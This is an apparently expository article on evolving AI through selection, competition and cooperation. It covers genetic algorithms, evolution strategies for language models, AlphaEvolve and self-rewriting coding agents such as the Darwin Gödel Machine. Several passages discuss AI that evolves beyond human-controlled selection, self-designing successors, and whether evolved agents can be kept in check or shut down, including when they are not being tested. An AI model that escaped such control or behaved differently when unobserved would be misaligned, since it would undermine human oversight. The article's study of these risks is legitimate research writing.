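# Evolution through competition and cooperation as a route to artificial intelligence, and its limits

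## Evolution as an algorithm

Evolutionary computation is a branch of computer science in which programs improve a set of designs. A program copies the designs with changes, tests the copies and then copies the better ones again. The designs may be strings of digits, pieces of software or neural networks, which are large sets of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. Researchers have worked on the method since the 1950s, much of it on engineering problems such as scheduling. Some researchers hoped it could also produce artificial intelligence, because the same process in nature produced the human mind, as the biologist Eörs Szathmáry points out in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

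The geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on whether AI systems will evolve to be selfish, lists them as variation, differential fitness and heritability. Individuals differ, the differences affect how many descendants each one leaves, and descendants resemble their parents. These conditions don't require genes or cells, which is why the philosopher Daniel Dennett could describe natural selection as an algorithm that runs on any material. Heritability is the easiest condition to overlook. If the calves of fast antelope were no faster than other calves, the herd would not get faster over generations, even if lions always ate the slowest animals.

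### The loop

In a computer, someone has to build in these conditions. The individuals, called variants, are candidate programs, networks or agents. A variant's fitness is either the number of descendants it leaves or the score that determines that number. A typical evolutionary algorithm runs as follows.

1. Make a first population of variants, usually at random.
2. Score each variant with a fitness function, a rule that the designers write.
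3. Choose parents, preferring high scorers. Some algorithms take only the best, while others leave weak variants a small chance.
4. Make children, either by joining pieces of two parents (crossover) or by changing a copy of one parent at random (mutation).
5. Replace some or all of the old population with the children and return to step 2, until a variant is good enough or the computing time runs out.

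An evolutionary algorithm can be run by hand with four variants, each a string of six bits, and a fitness function that counts the ones. The two best strings become parents. They produce two children by crossover, with the cut after the third bit, and each parent also produces one child by mutation, which flips a single bit.

| Generation | Variant | Origin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110010 | random | 3 |
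| 0 | 000101 | random | 2 |
| 0 | 001000 | random | 1 |
| 0 | 000000 | random | 0 |
| 1 | 110101 | crossover | 4 |
| 1 | 000010 | crossover | 1 |
| 1 | 111010 | mutation of 110010 | 4 |
| 1 | 000001 | mutation of 000101 | 1 |
| 2 | 111101 | crossover | 5 |
| 2 | 110010 | crossover | 3 |
| 2 | 110111 | mutation of 110101 | 5 |
| 2 | 101010 | mutation of 111010 | 3 |

The mean score rises from 1.5 to 2.5 to 4. Half of the eight children score lower than every parent they had, and the improvement comes entirely from discarding them. The string 110010 was the best of generation 0, but when crossover happens to recreate it in generation 2, it is joint worst. It has lost its chance of reproducing even though it still has three ones, because selection compares each variant with the rest of the population. The two best strings in generation 2 are 111101 and 110111, and joining the first half of the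 former to the second half of the latter gives the best possible string, 111111.

A computer can list all 64 strings of six bits, so searching them does not require evolution. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ strings of 300 bits, which is too many to list. Turing (1950) compared orderly and random search using the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can test 51, 52 and so on, or pick numbers at random until one works (the answer is 81). The orderly method may have to go through a long stretch without solutions first. Evolution cannot use it anyway, because nothing could keep a record of every genetic combination already tried.

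The algorithm's success depends heavily on how designers write the fitness function. Suppose that 111111 scored one and every other string scored zero. All of generation 0 would tie, so selection could not favor any string and the search would be random. Designers therefore try to give credit for partial progress. For example, if a staff schedule must avoid overload, a score based only on the worst peak does not reward improvements elsewhere in the schedule. A better score also counts how often and for how long the schedule exceeds the acceptable load.

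### Gradient training

Developers train today's large AI systems mainly with a different procedure, gradient descent. It works on a single network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. A training program measures the network's error on some examples, then uses calculus to find how a slight increase in each weight would change that error. It shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process.

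If a model has a single weight w and an error of (w − 3)², the slope at w = 1 is −4, so increasing w reduces the error. Gradient descent with a step of 0.1 times the slope moves w to 1.4, and the error drops from 4 to 2.56. An evolutionary algorithm would instead make several copies of the model with random changes to w, measure the error of each and keep the best, without ever computing the slope.

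Having only a single score per variant hardly matters when evolution is adjusting one weight. With a billion weights, that score provides very little information, while a gradient provides a direction for every weight at once. Turing saw the same limit in teaching by reward and punishment alone, where the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Evolution's advantage is that it needs only the score. A line of code is either in a program or not, so there is no slope to compute, but a programmer can still run both versions and see which does better.

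*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) likens gradient descent to the development of a single organism. It compares natural selection to the choices that developers, consumers and regulators make about which models to use, copy or ban. The comparison seems right, and it means that the two processes can run together. Gradient descent shapes each model, and people then choose which models to keep.

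### Breeders and ecosystems

It matters a great deal who or what does the selecting. In the bit-string run, a person wrote the score, and the program used it to choose what to copy. *Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, calls this a "breeder" scenario, in which humans impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction. It contrasts this with an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and nobody writes a fitness function. Variants copy themselves, those that copy faster or last longer become more common, and fitness is just the number of descendants. Dairy cattle are an example of breeder selection, and city rats of ecosystem selection.

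Both sides of a dispute over how dangerous evolving AI is use this distinction. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), writes that "everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction", and matches the two scenarios to his own earlier contrast between domestication and blind evolution. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, agree with him that uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat but disagree about how close it is.

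The breeder–ecosystem distinction can be harder to apply to real cases than to cattle and rats. When thousands of companies and millions of customers decide which AI models spread, people are choosing, but no one person has set the criterion. Even a breeder who firmly controls selection may not control variation. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models AI systems that design their own successors. Humans control the fitness function by deciding which systems receive computing power, but the programs determine the "transition kernel", the rule for what kind of descendant each kind of program produces. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the breeder–ecosystem distinction useful but doubt that regulators can apply it until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds.

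### Fitness that depends on rivals

A string with three ones scores three regardless of its neighbours. In an ecosystem, an organism's fitness usually does depend on its neighbours, because they eat the same food or fight over it. Biologists call selection frequency-dependent when a variant's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* traces the idea to the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher, who in 1930 asked why many species have about as many males as females even though most of the males never mate. Fisher answered by counting grandchildren. If females outnumber males, the average male has more offspring than the average female, so parents who produce sons have more grandchildren. Sons then become more common until the numbers are equal and the advantage disappears.

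A payoff table describes such cases exactly by listing how much each type's fitness rises or falls, relative to a baseline, when it meets an animal of its own or another type. A negative entry means fewer offspring than the baseline. The standard example is the hawk–dove game, in which two animals compete for a prize that adds 2 to fitness. A hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury, which lowers its fitness by 4. A dove retreats from a hawk and shares the prize with another dove. When two hawks meet, each wins half the time and is injured half the time, so its average payoff is (2 − 4)/2 = −1.

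| Payoff to | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

Let x be the share of hawks, and let the animals meet at random. A hawk then earns −x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − 3x on average, and a dove earns 1 − x. In a population of doves, the first hawk earns 2 while the doves earn 1, so hawks spread. They stop spreading when the two payoffs are equal, at x = ½, where both types earn 0.5, half of what each animal would earn if all were doves.

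To follow the population on its way there, theorists use the replicator equation, which the mathematicians Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978. As Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, set it out, a type's share grows at a per-head rate equal to its own payoff minus the population's average payoff:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of type i, fᵢ is its payoff in the present population and f̄ is the average payoff. For hawks and doves, the equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x), so the share of hawks, x, rises when it is below one half and falls when it is above. When hawks are 10 per cent of the population, a hawk earns 1.7 against an average of 0.98, and the share of hawks rises. At 90 per cent, a hawk earns −0.7 against an average of −0.62, and the share falls.

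When two types have different payoffs, they may coexist stably, one may drive out the other from any mixed start, or whichever is common enough at the outset may win. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that with three types that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the shares may never settle. The equation assumes a population so large that chance averages out. It also contains no mutation, so a type that starts at zero stays at zero. It therefore describes how selection sorts existing variants, but not where new ones come from.

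The average payoff in the hawk–dove game is 1 − 2x², where x is the share of hawks. When hawks start as a handful, they earn more than doves and spread until they make up half of the population, and the average payoff falls from nearly 1 to 0.5. Selection between rivals therefore need not improve the group. It can also help, since in a population that starts with 90 per cent hawks, the average rises from −0.62 to 0.5.

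This does not contradict Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* cites as a proof that mean fitness always rises in the absence of mutation, because that result assumes each variant has a fixed fitness. Under that assumption, the replicator equation shows that mean fitness increases at a rate equal to the variance in fitness across the population, which is never negative. Hawks violate the assumption because each additional hawk lowers the payoff of everyone it meets. For AI, this means that a rising score on a fixed test shows improvement on that test, but a system can beat its rivals without improving at anything.

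The two-type game simplifies a study that had a more encouraging result. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why snakes wrestle without using their fangs and deer refrain from striking an opponent's exposed side. They simulated five strategies, with 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen pairings. A win paid 60 points and a serious injury cost 100. Hawk did badly against itself, averaging −19.5 points. Retaliator, which fights harmlessly unless its opponent turns dangerous and then fights dangerously too, was what they called evolutionarily stable, roughly meaning that once most of a population has adopted it, no mutant does better.

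Retaliators meeting each other averaged 29 points, exactly what the entirely peaceful strategy, Mouse, earned against itself. So the loss in the hawk–dove game follows partly from its short list of strategies. If the list includes one that punishes aggression, a population of selfish individuals can keep the peace without losing points. However, the result depends on the numbers chosen. Maynard Smith and Price report that raising the chance of serious injury from a dangerous move from 10 to 90 per cent would make Hawk stable, because striking first would then usually decide the contest.

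### Where the idea came from

The proposal to produce intelligence through evolution is almost as old as the electronic computer. Turing estimated that sixty programmers working steadily for fifty years might write a program able to pass for a human in conversation, provided that "nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He wanted a quicker method and suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. Since the first child machine would probably be poor, the experimenter would have to try one, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection.

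That makes it a breeder scheme, and Turing expected it to be faster than natural evolution because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a mutation to fix it. Turing had already taught one simple child machine a few things, but his method was "too unorthodox" for the experiment to count as a success.

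Others soon simulated evolution on computers, including Nils Aall Barricelli in 1953. In the United States in the early 1960s, Lawrence Fogel tried to create artificial intelligence by evolving finite-state machines that made predictions. A finite-state machine has a few internal states and a table that gives an output and the next state for every state and incoming symbol. Fogel's program added states, deleted them or altered the table, and kept the machines that predicted best. In Germany, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel applied a similar method to problems in fluid dynamics, at first with dice instead of a computer.

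John Holland, at the University of Michigan, developed genetic algorithms, which evolve populations of bit strings using crossover as well as mutation. The run above is a small example. Holland wanted to understand how adaptation works in general more than he wanted to solve particular problems. Artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers, has a similar aim. In systems such as Tierra and Avida, small programs copy themselves inside the computer's memory.

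None of these early systems came close to having a mind, which leaves open whether such processes could produce general intelligence with better sources of variation and far more computation. It is also unclear what competition and cooperation contribute. Competition might make agents cleverer, or it might only favour aggressive ones, and cooperation has to survive among agents that are competing to reproduce. The last question is whether people can keep an evolved agent within limits, and correct it or shut it down, whether or not it is being tested. Turing thought that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. The answer may also depend on whether anyone is choosing which agents reproduce.

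## How new variants arise, from random mutation to language models

Selection can only choose among variants that already exist, so an evolving system is limited by how it produces new ones. The method hardly matters for six-bit strings, because flipping a random bit of 110111 gives the best possible string one time in six. But in a computer program or a large neural network, nearly every random change does nothing or breaks something. Much of the field's history is a search for ways to produce changes that are more likely to help.

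### Why random changes to programs fail

Genetic programming is the branch of evolutionary computation that evolves computer programs. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) explains why this is difficult by comparing programs with neural networks. A network's weights are continuous numbers, so a small enough change to them changes its behaviour only slightly. Code changes in discrete steps, and replacing one variable name with another can make a working program crash.

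Researchers measured how often a single random mutation could fix several bugs at once. They took a short program that should add four bits and report whether the sum is odd, and planted up to five bugs in it: four misnamed variables and a wrong divisor. A standard mutation operator then had one change in which to repair the program. Its success rate fell exponentially as they added bugs, and none of 100,000 mutations fixed all five. If a mutation has one chance in a hundred of making each correction, it has one in ten billion of making all five.

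Selection normally overcomes such odds by keeping partial repairs, so that corrections can arrive one at a time. This can fail on parity, the task here. A program that adds only three of the four bits is right for exactly half of the sixteen possible inputs, the same as one that adds two or always answers "even", so the score does not improve until the program adds all four.

### Encodings and crossover

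An encoding is the rule that translates a string of genes into a finished design. If the string for a table lists the four leg lengths separately, almost every mutation makes the table wobble. If one number sets all four lengths, every mutation yields a table that stands, but no mutation can produce a table for a sloping floor. Whoever designs the encoding therefore has to guess which variants will be useful.

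In animals, development serves as the encoding. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) describes how development makes some changes in limb shape or wing pattern common and others rare, and how it lets several traits change together and still fit each other. Development itself evolved, but biologists disagree about whether natural selection can improve it to help future adaptation, since selection cannot favour a trait for benefits that have not arrived yet. Watson and colleagues look for an answer in learning theory. A system that has learnt from past examples can do well on new ones with the same structure, and perhaps development shaped by past environments can likewise help animals adapt to new environments that share their structure.

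Crossover combines parts that have worked well in different parents. It worked for 111101 and 110111 because each bit counts separately and has a fixed place. But the second half of a program usually relies on names and values that the first half set up. Genetic programming therefore often stores a program as a tree of nested operations and swaps whole branches, which keeps the child grammatical but doesn't ensure that it is useful.

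Neural networks have their own version of the problem, because two networks can compute the same thing with their neurons in a different order, and ten neurons can be ordered in more than three million ways. If the first parent has neurons A and B and the second has B and A, a child that takes its first neuron from the first parent and its second neuron from the second parent gets A twice and lacks B.

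Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen introduced NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), probably the best-known method for evolving neural networks, in 2002. NEAT starts with very small networks and mutates both their weights and their wiring, occasionally adding a connection or a neuron. Each new connection gets a serial number that its descendants inherit. At crossover, the program matches the parents' connections by number, so it combines parts that share an origin. Because a new neuron usually makes a network worse until the network's weights have adjusted, NEAT also groups similar networks into species and lets each network compete mainly with others in its species.

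NEAT did well on small control problems, such as balancing poles on a moving cart. Researchers who wanted larger networks mostly dropped crossover. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, note that genetic algorithms with mutation alone had scaled to networks with about four million weights by the late 2010s.

### Evolution strategies

Rechenberg and Schwefel's evolution strategies developed in another direction. The modern form keeps a single parent network and does not pick a winner among its children. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used this version:

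1. Make n copies of a network with weights θ and add random noise to every weight. Copy i has weights θ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a list of random numbers, one per weight, and σ sets how large the changes are.
2. Run each copy on the task and record its score, F(θ + σεᵢ).
3. Multiply each copy's noise by its score and average the results, which gives an estimate of the gradient:

(1/nσ) Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

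4. Move θ a small step in that direction, discard the copies and start again.

Noise that led to a high score counts for more in the sum, so the parent moves towards the better copies. For the model with a single weight w and an error of (w − 3)², the score can be minus the error. At w = 1, with σ = 0.1, two copies with noise of +1 and −1 have weights of 1.1 and 0.9 and score −3.61 and −4.41. Multiplying each score by its noise and adding the results gives −3.61 + 4.41 = 0.8. Dividing by nσ = 0.2 gives 4, exactly the slope that calculus gives. A step of 0.1 times the slope takes w to 1.4, the same value that gradient descent reached.

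The gradient estimate gets noisier with more weights, because each copy gets a single score, which is applied to all of its changes, helpful or not. If the score is a smooth function and the program first subtracts the average score, the estimate equals the true gradient plus a random error. This error is typically √((d + 1)/n) times as long as the gradient, where d is the number of weights and n is the number of copies. With a million weights and a hundred copies, it is typically a hundred times as long.

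Salimans and colleagues argued that the difficulty of training depends on the problem's "intrinsic dimension", roughly the number of independent directions in which a change affects the score, rather than on the number of weights. They imagined a linear model that receives every input twice. Duplicating the inputs doubles the number of weights but makes the model no harder to train, because each pair of weights acts as one.

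"Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning" revived interest in evolution strategies. With 1,440 workers running in parallel, a simulated humanoid learnt to walk in under ten minutes. The workers shared their random seeds, so each could regenerate the noise the others had added to the network's parameters and had to send only its score. On most Atari games the method matched A3C, a form of reinforcement learning (training that makes actions more likely when they have led to reward), but it needed three to ten times as much data.

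### Thirty copies of a language model

A large language model is a network with billions of weights that has learnt to continue text. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion weights using evolution strategies with thirty copies, although the formula seems to rule this out, since keeping the error no longer than the gradient would take billions of copies. They trained the models on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 for 950. They compared the result with two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO.

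| Countdown accuracy (%) | Before | Best of PPO and GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies' reported lead over reinforcement learning may not be real. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that the method came within three or four percentage points of GRPO, and suggested that differences in software, settings or scoring might explain the disagreement. A result that close is still remarkable, because evolution strategies never compute a gradient.

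In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) then found that after an early phase of training, all thirty copies usually scored worse than their parent, yet the parent kept improving. Salimans and colleagues had thought it crucial that some copies beat the parent now and then.

The explanation is partly geometric. In a space of billions of dimensions, random changes with the same σ all have almost the same length. Around a well-trained parent the score falls in many directions, so every copy loses about the same amount. Suppose the parent scores 80 and the loss is 10. A copy whose noise points slightly towards better scores might get 71, and one whose noise points slightly away from them 69. Both score below the parent, but the gap between them still shows which direction improves the score. Dailey and colleagues checked this by making large and small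 changes along the same 300 directions. In most cases, the directions that did relatively well with small changes also tended to do so with large ones. Training with a much smaller σ produced copies that beat the parent, but it made less progress because tiny irregularities in the score obscured the overall trend.

This can hardly be called natural selection, because no copy survives. The next parent is the old one plus a weighted combination of the noise added to all the copies. When Dailey and colleagues instead moved the parent towards the best of the thirty copies, using the usual step size, the model still improved, but clearly less.

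The blend remains extremely noisy. For a model with 7 billion weights and thirty copies, Dailey and colleagues calculate that each unit of movement in the useful direction comes with about 15,000 units in irrelevant ones. The reason this does so little harm lies in their formula for the expected gain from a step, which subtracts a penalty for noise:

penalty = (α²/2N) tr(Q)

Here α is the step size, N is the number of copies, and tr(Q) adds up how sharply the score curves downwards in each direction. A flat direction adds nothing, however far the network drifts along it. If the score curves in only r directions, by an amount λ in each, the penalty is α²rλ/2N, which doesn't depend on the number of weights. This gives a more exact meaning to Salimans and colleagues' point about the weights that matter. Adding copies helps only until the penalty is negligible, which happened at around thirty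 copies in the Sudoku runs.

Some researchers think the drift can do harm. *Hyper-ES* (2026) contains a proof that nearly every random direction in such a space lies almost at right angles to the useful one. For 7 billion weights, the typical deviation from 90° is less than a thousandth of a degree. Because accumulated drift can make training unstable, the method searches a much smaller space of directions relevant to the task. The title of Abdi and colleagues' paper names a related danger, catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns a new one. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) confirmed that evolution strategies move a model much farther than GRPO does, but found that large drift need not cause forgetting. They could also ignore the smaller weight changes and keep most of the performance, as one would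 expect if most of the movement has little effect on performance.

All of these runs began with a model already trained by gradient descent. Starting from random weights takes far larger populations, and *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method, EGGROLL, that makes these practical. Ordinary noise for a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights takes 16.8 million random numbers. EGGROLL can instead multiply two strips of 4,096 numbers to get a simpler pattern of the same size. A formula in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) implies that this raises the variance of the estimate by only about 0.1 per cent for such a block.

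Sarkar and colleagues used evolution to train a language model with only whole-number arithmetic, testing up to 1,048,576 variants per step. The model reached 3.40 bits per byte on unseen text (lower is better), against 3.58 for a more conventional network trained with gradients. The two networks had different designs, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the training method, but they do show that evolution can train a language model from scratch.

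### Language models as a source of mutations

The breakthrough for programs came when a language model was used to write the mutations. Lehman and colleagues used a fairly small model, with 300 million weights, trained on changes programmers had made to their files, each with a short message describing its purpose. Given a program and a message such as "Small change to make_walker function", the model writes a plausible edit. It could fix all five bugs in the parity program in a single edit, because it had learnt which changes belong together.

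"Evolution through Large Models" used a language model to evolve Python programs that build two-dimensional walking robots in a simulator, a task absent from the model's training. The search started from a mediocre handwritten design and produced hundreds of thousands of programs whose robots could walk. It kept the best robot of each body type instead of only the best overall.

Google DeepMind applied the same idea to open mathematical problems with FunSearch in 2023. One problem is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions per dimension, without putting three in a line. In eight dimensions, the largest known set had 496 points. FunSearch evolved a short function that chooses the points one by one and produced a set of 512.

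Its successor, AlphaEvolve, came out in May 2025 and can edit whole programs. It works as follows.

1. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, which runs a program and returns its scores.
2. AlphaEvolve draws a parent from an archive of past programs, together with a few others as inspiration.
3. It sends them with their scores to Google's Gemini models, which reply with edits to the parent.
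4. It applies the edits and runs the evaluator, starting with cheap tests so that hopeless programs fail early.
5. It adds promising programs to the archive, which preserves variety as well as high scores, and returns to step 2.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. The system also found a rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers that recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. In both cases a program can score each candidate without human help. The method is of little use where nobody can write such a program.

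### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve's archive holds solutions to a user's problem, whereas *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose variants are programming agents that write their own successors. The name refers to a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are out of reach in practice, so Zhang and colleagues instead use a benchmark to test each change and reject the bad ones. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attempt, EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s that revised its own rules of thumb but depended on its user to weed out the bad ones.

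Each agent is a language model plus the code around it, which supplies instructions and tools and sets the order of work. Only the code evolves. The archive begins with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files, and it keeps every later agent that can still edit code, however well it performs.

To choose a parent, the program gives each agent in the archive a weight:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + c)

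The agent's score is s, as a fraction of tasks solved, and c is the number of its children that can still edit code. The chance of selection is proportional to w. In an archive of three agents it might look like this:

| Score | Children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

The second-best agent is the likeliest parent because nobody has tried building on it yet, and even the weakest keeps a chance.

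For the self-edit, OpenAI's o1 model reads the log from a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then adds the improvement to its own code to make the child. The child first attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts fifty more. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, the most promising agents then attempt another 140. Polyglot, a second benchmark with exercises in several programming languages, uses a shorter series of tests.

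Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds of this, and repeated the experiment with parts of the system removed.

| Tasks solved (%) | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system, best agent | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| No archive: only the latest working agent can be a parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| No self-modification: the starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |

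Removing the archive lowered performance the most. Without it, a single bad edit affects every later agent, whereas the full system can return to an earlier one. Two of the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents. Self-modification mattered less. When the starting agent made all the edits, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system.

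I would not rely on the exact figures, though, because picking the best of many agents by a noisy test also picks lucky ones. The winner's score fell from 38.0 per cent to 30.7 per cent on the full Polyglot benchmark. The full system also cost about $22,000 per run on SWE-bench, compared with about $10,000 for the versions without an archive or without self-modification.

The gains from the evolved code carried over unevenly to other language models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model that the best SWE-bench agent had evolved with, the agent solved 59.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent for the starting agent. The best Polyglot agent had evolved with o3-mini. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model on that benchmark, it scored 33.3 per cent, compared with 32.0 per cent for the starting agent. Some of its improvements had probably made up for weaknesses in o3-mini that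 Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't have.

### Judging a parent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that a good programmer is also good at improving programmers. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues at KAUST in Saudi Arabia introduced in 2025, judges an agent by its whole family instead. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, give the rule as a formula:

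CMP(a) = S/(S + F)

S and F are the numbers of tasks that agent a and all its descendants have solved and failed. CMP stands for "clade metaproductivity", where a clade is an ancestor with all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 50 of 100 tasks, and its two children solve 40 and 30. The clade's success rate is 120 out of 300, or 40 per cent. Agent B solves 35, but its children solve 55 and 60, so its clade's rate is 50 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine would give A the higher weight, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B.

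A family with few results may look good or bad by luck. The program therefore draws a random value for each family from the range its results make plausible, and expands the family with the highest draw. This procedure, called Thompson sampling, gives little-tested families a fair chance. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true CMP of every agent would be enough to simulate Schmidhuber's ideal machine. A real search can only estimate CMP, and a new agent has no descendants to judge it by.

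Another limit of the Darwin Gödel Machine is that its agents can't change the human-written step in which o1 proposes improvements. *Hyperagents* (2026) removes this limit by combining the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the edits into one program, all of which can be edited. A change can then improve how the system makes later changes. The tasks also no longer have to involve programming, because the system doesn't rely on skill at the task being the same as skill at self-modification.

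Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) applied a similar design to optimisation software in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*. One agent edits the software, while a second rewrites both the first agent's instructions and its own. They report that after 100 rounds, starting from a naive program, the software outperformed the leading human-made systems on three classes of problem.

### How much of this is the language model?

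A sceptic can argue that the intelligence in these systems was in the language model all along, and that evolution only filters its output. Zhang and colleagues partly agree, accepting that the underlying model limits what their agents can do. Results from 2026 further support the sceptic's argument. Iacob and colleagues combined the Huxley-Gödel rule with the design of *Hyperagents* and ran the search with GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model, on a programming benchmark called DeepSWE. During the search, the agent that solved the tasks ran at the model's low reasoning effort setting, while the agent that edited the code ran at the high one.

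| Held-out tasks solved (%) | GPT-6 Astra in a standard agent | GPT-6 Astra in the evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 68.8 | 75.0 |
| Medium effort | 76.8 | 78.6 |
| High effort | 83.0 | 82.1 |

Evolution added six points at low effort and nothing at high effort, though Iacob and colleagues' own system, in which the evaluators also evolve, still gained a little at high effort. Telling the standard agent to think harder improved scores more than the evolved code did. The evolved agent's scores are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests a small set of test tasks, so gaps of a point or two mean little. Still, these gains are much smaller than the jump from 20 to 50 per cent in 2025. Better tools and instructions seem to help less when the model is already strong.

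Selection does more than filter when it can accumulate improvements. Suppose a solution needs six improvements, and the model finds each with a chance of one in a hundred. Filtering complete solutions would take about a trillion samples. If the evaluator can recognise each improvement and the next edit builds on it, about 600 samples are enough. The ablations are consistent with this. Without its archive, the Darwin Gödel Machine made almost no progress, even with the same language model and the same number of rounds.

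The fairest test gives repeated sampling the same budget as evolution. Novikov and colleagues came close to this with a version of AlphaEvolve that kept sending the original program to the language model instead of building on earlier successes. When they plotted results against the amount of computation used, the full system did better on both matrix multiplication and a problem about packing spheres. The evidence for self-improving agents is weaker. Zhang and colleagues did not test what the starting agent could achieve with $22,000 of extra attempts. Some of the code that their agents evolved also used repeated sampling, making several attempts at a task and having a language model choose the best. Part of the gain may therefore come from spending more on each task.

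Random edits can lead to bigger improvements than a language model's edits. *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models* (2023) compared the model's edits with standard random edits to existing software. The model's edits compiled and passed the tests more often, but when the search built on earlier edits, it found the biggest improvement using the standard ones. The models of 2023 were weak by present standards, so the result may not hold today. The risk is that a model trained on human code proposes edits a human would probably have tried. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) examines a related concern, that a model's repeated edits converge on similar programs.

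The sceptic's point has more force against the larger hope of producing intelligence by evolution. The language model learnt from human writing through gradient descent, so a search that begins with one already has much of what evolution was supposed to supply. Evolution can also produce training data for language models. Lehman and colleagues retrained their model on evolved robot programs, and it could then design a walker to suit a given terrain, which no human-written example had taught it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future agents might rewrite the code that trains their own language models, but they postponed that experiment because of its cost.

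## Competition between evolving opponents

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine use the same evaluator throughout a run. A fixed test helps only while some variants pass it and others fail. Once nearly all of them pass, their scores are too similar for selection to favor the better ones. The designers can write a harder test, but then progress depends on how often and how well they do it. Coevolution can raise the difficulty automatically, because the test is itself an evolving opponent and every improvement on one side makes the other side's task harder.

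The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed in 1973 that species in nature are always under this pressure. His Red Queen hypothesis holds that a species has to keep adapting just to hold its place, because its competitors and parasites adapt too. The name comes from a character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is.

### Test cases that evolve

A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons that puts numbers in order. Each step compares the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if they are out of order. Three numbers need three steps, which compare positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. The list 3, 2, 1 becomes 2, 3, 1, then 2, 1, 3, then 1, 2, 3. Shorter networks are better but hard to find. For sixteen numbers, the best human design had 65 steps in 1962 and 60 in 1969.

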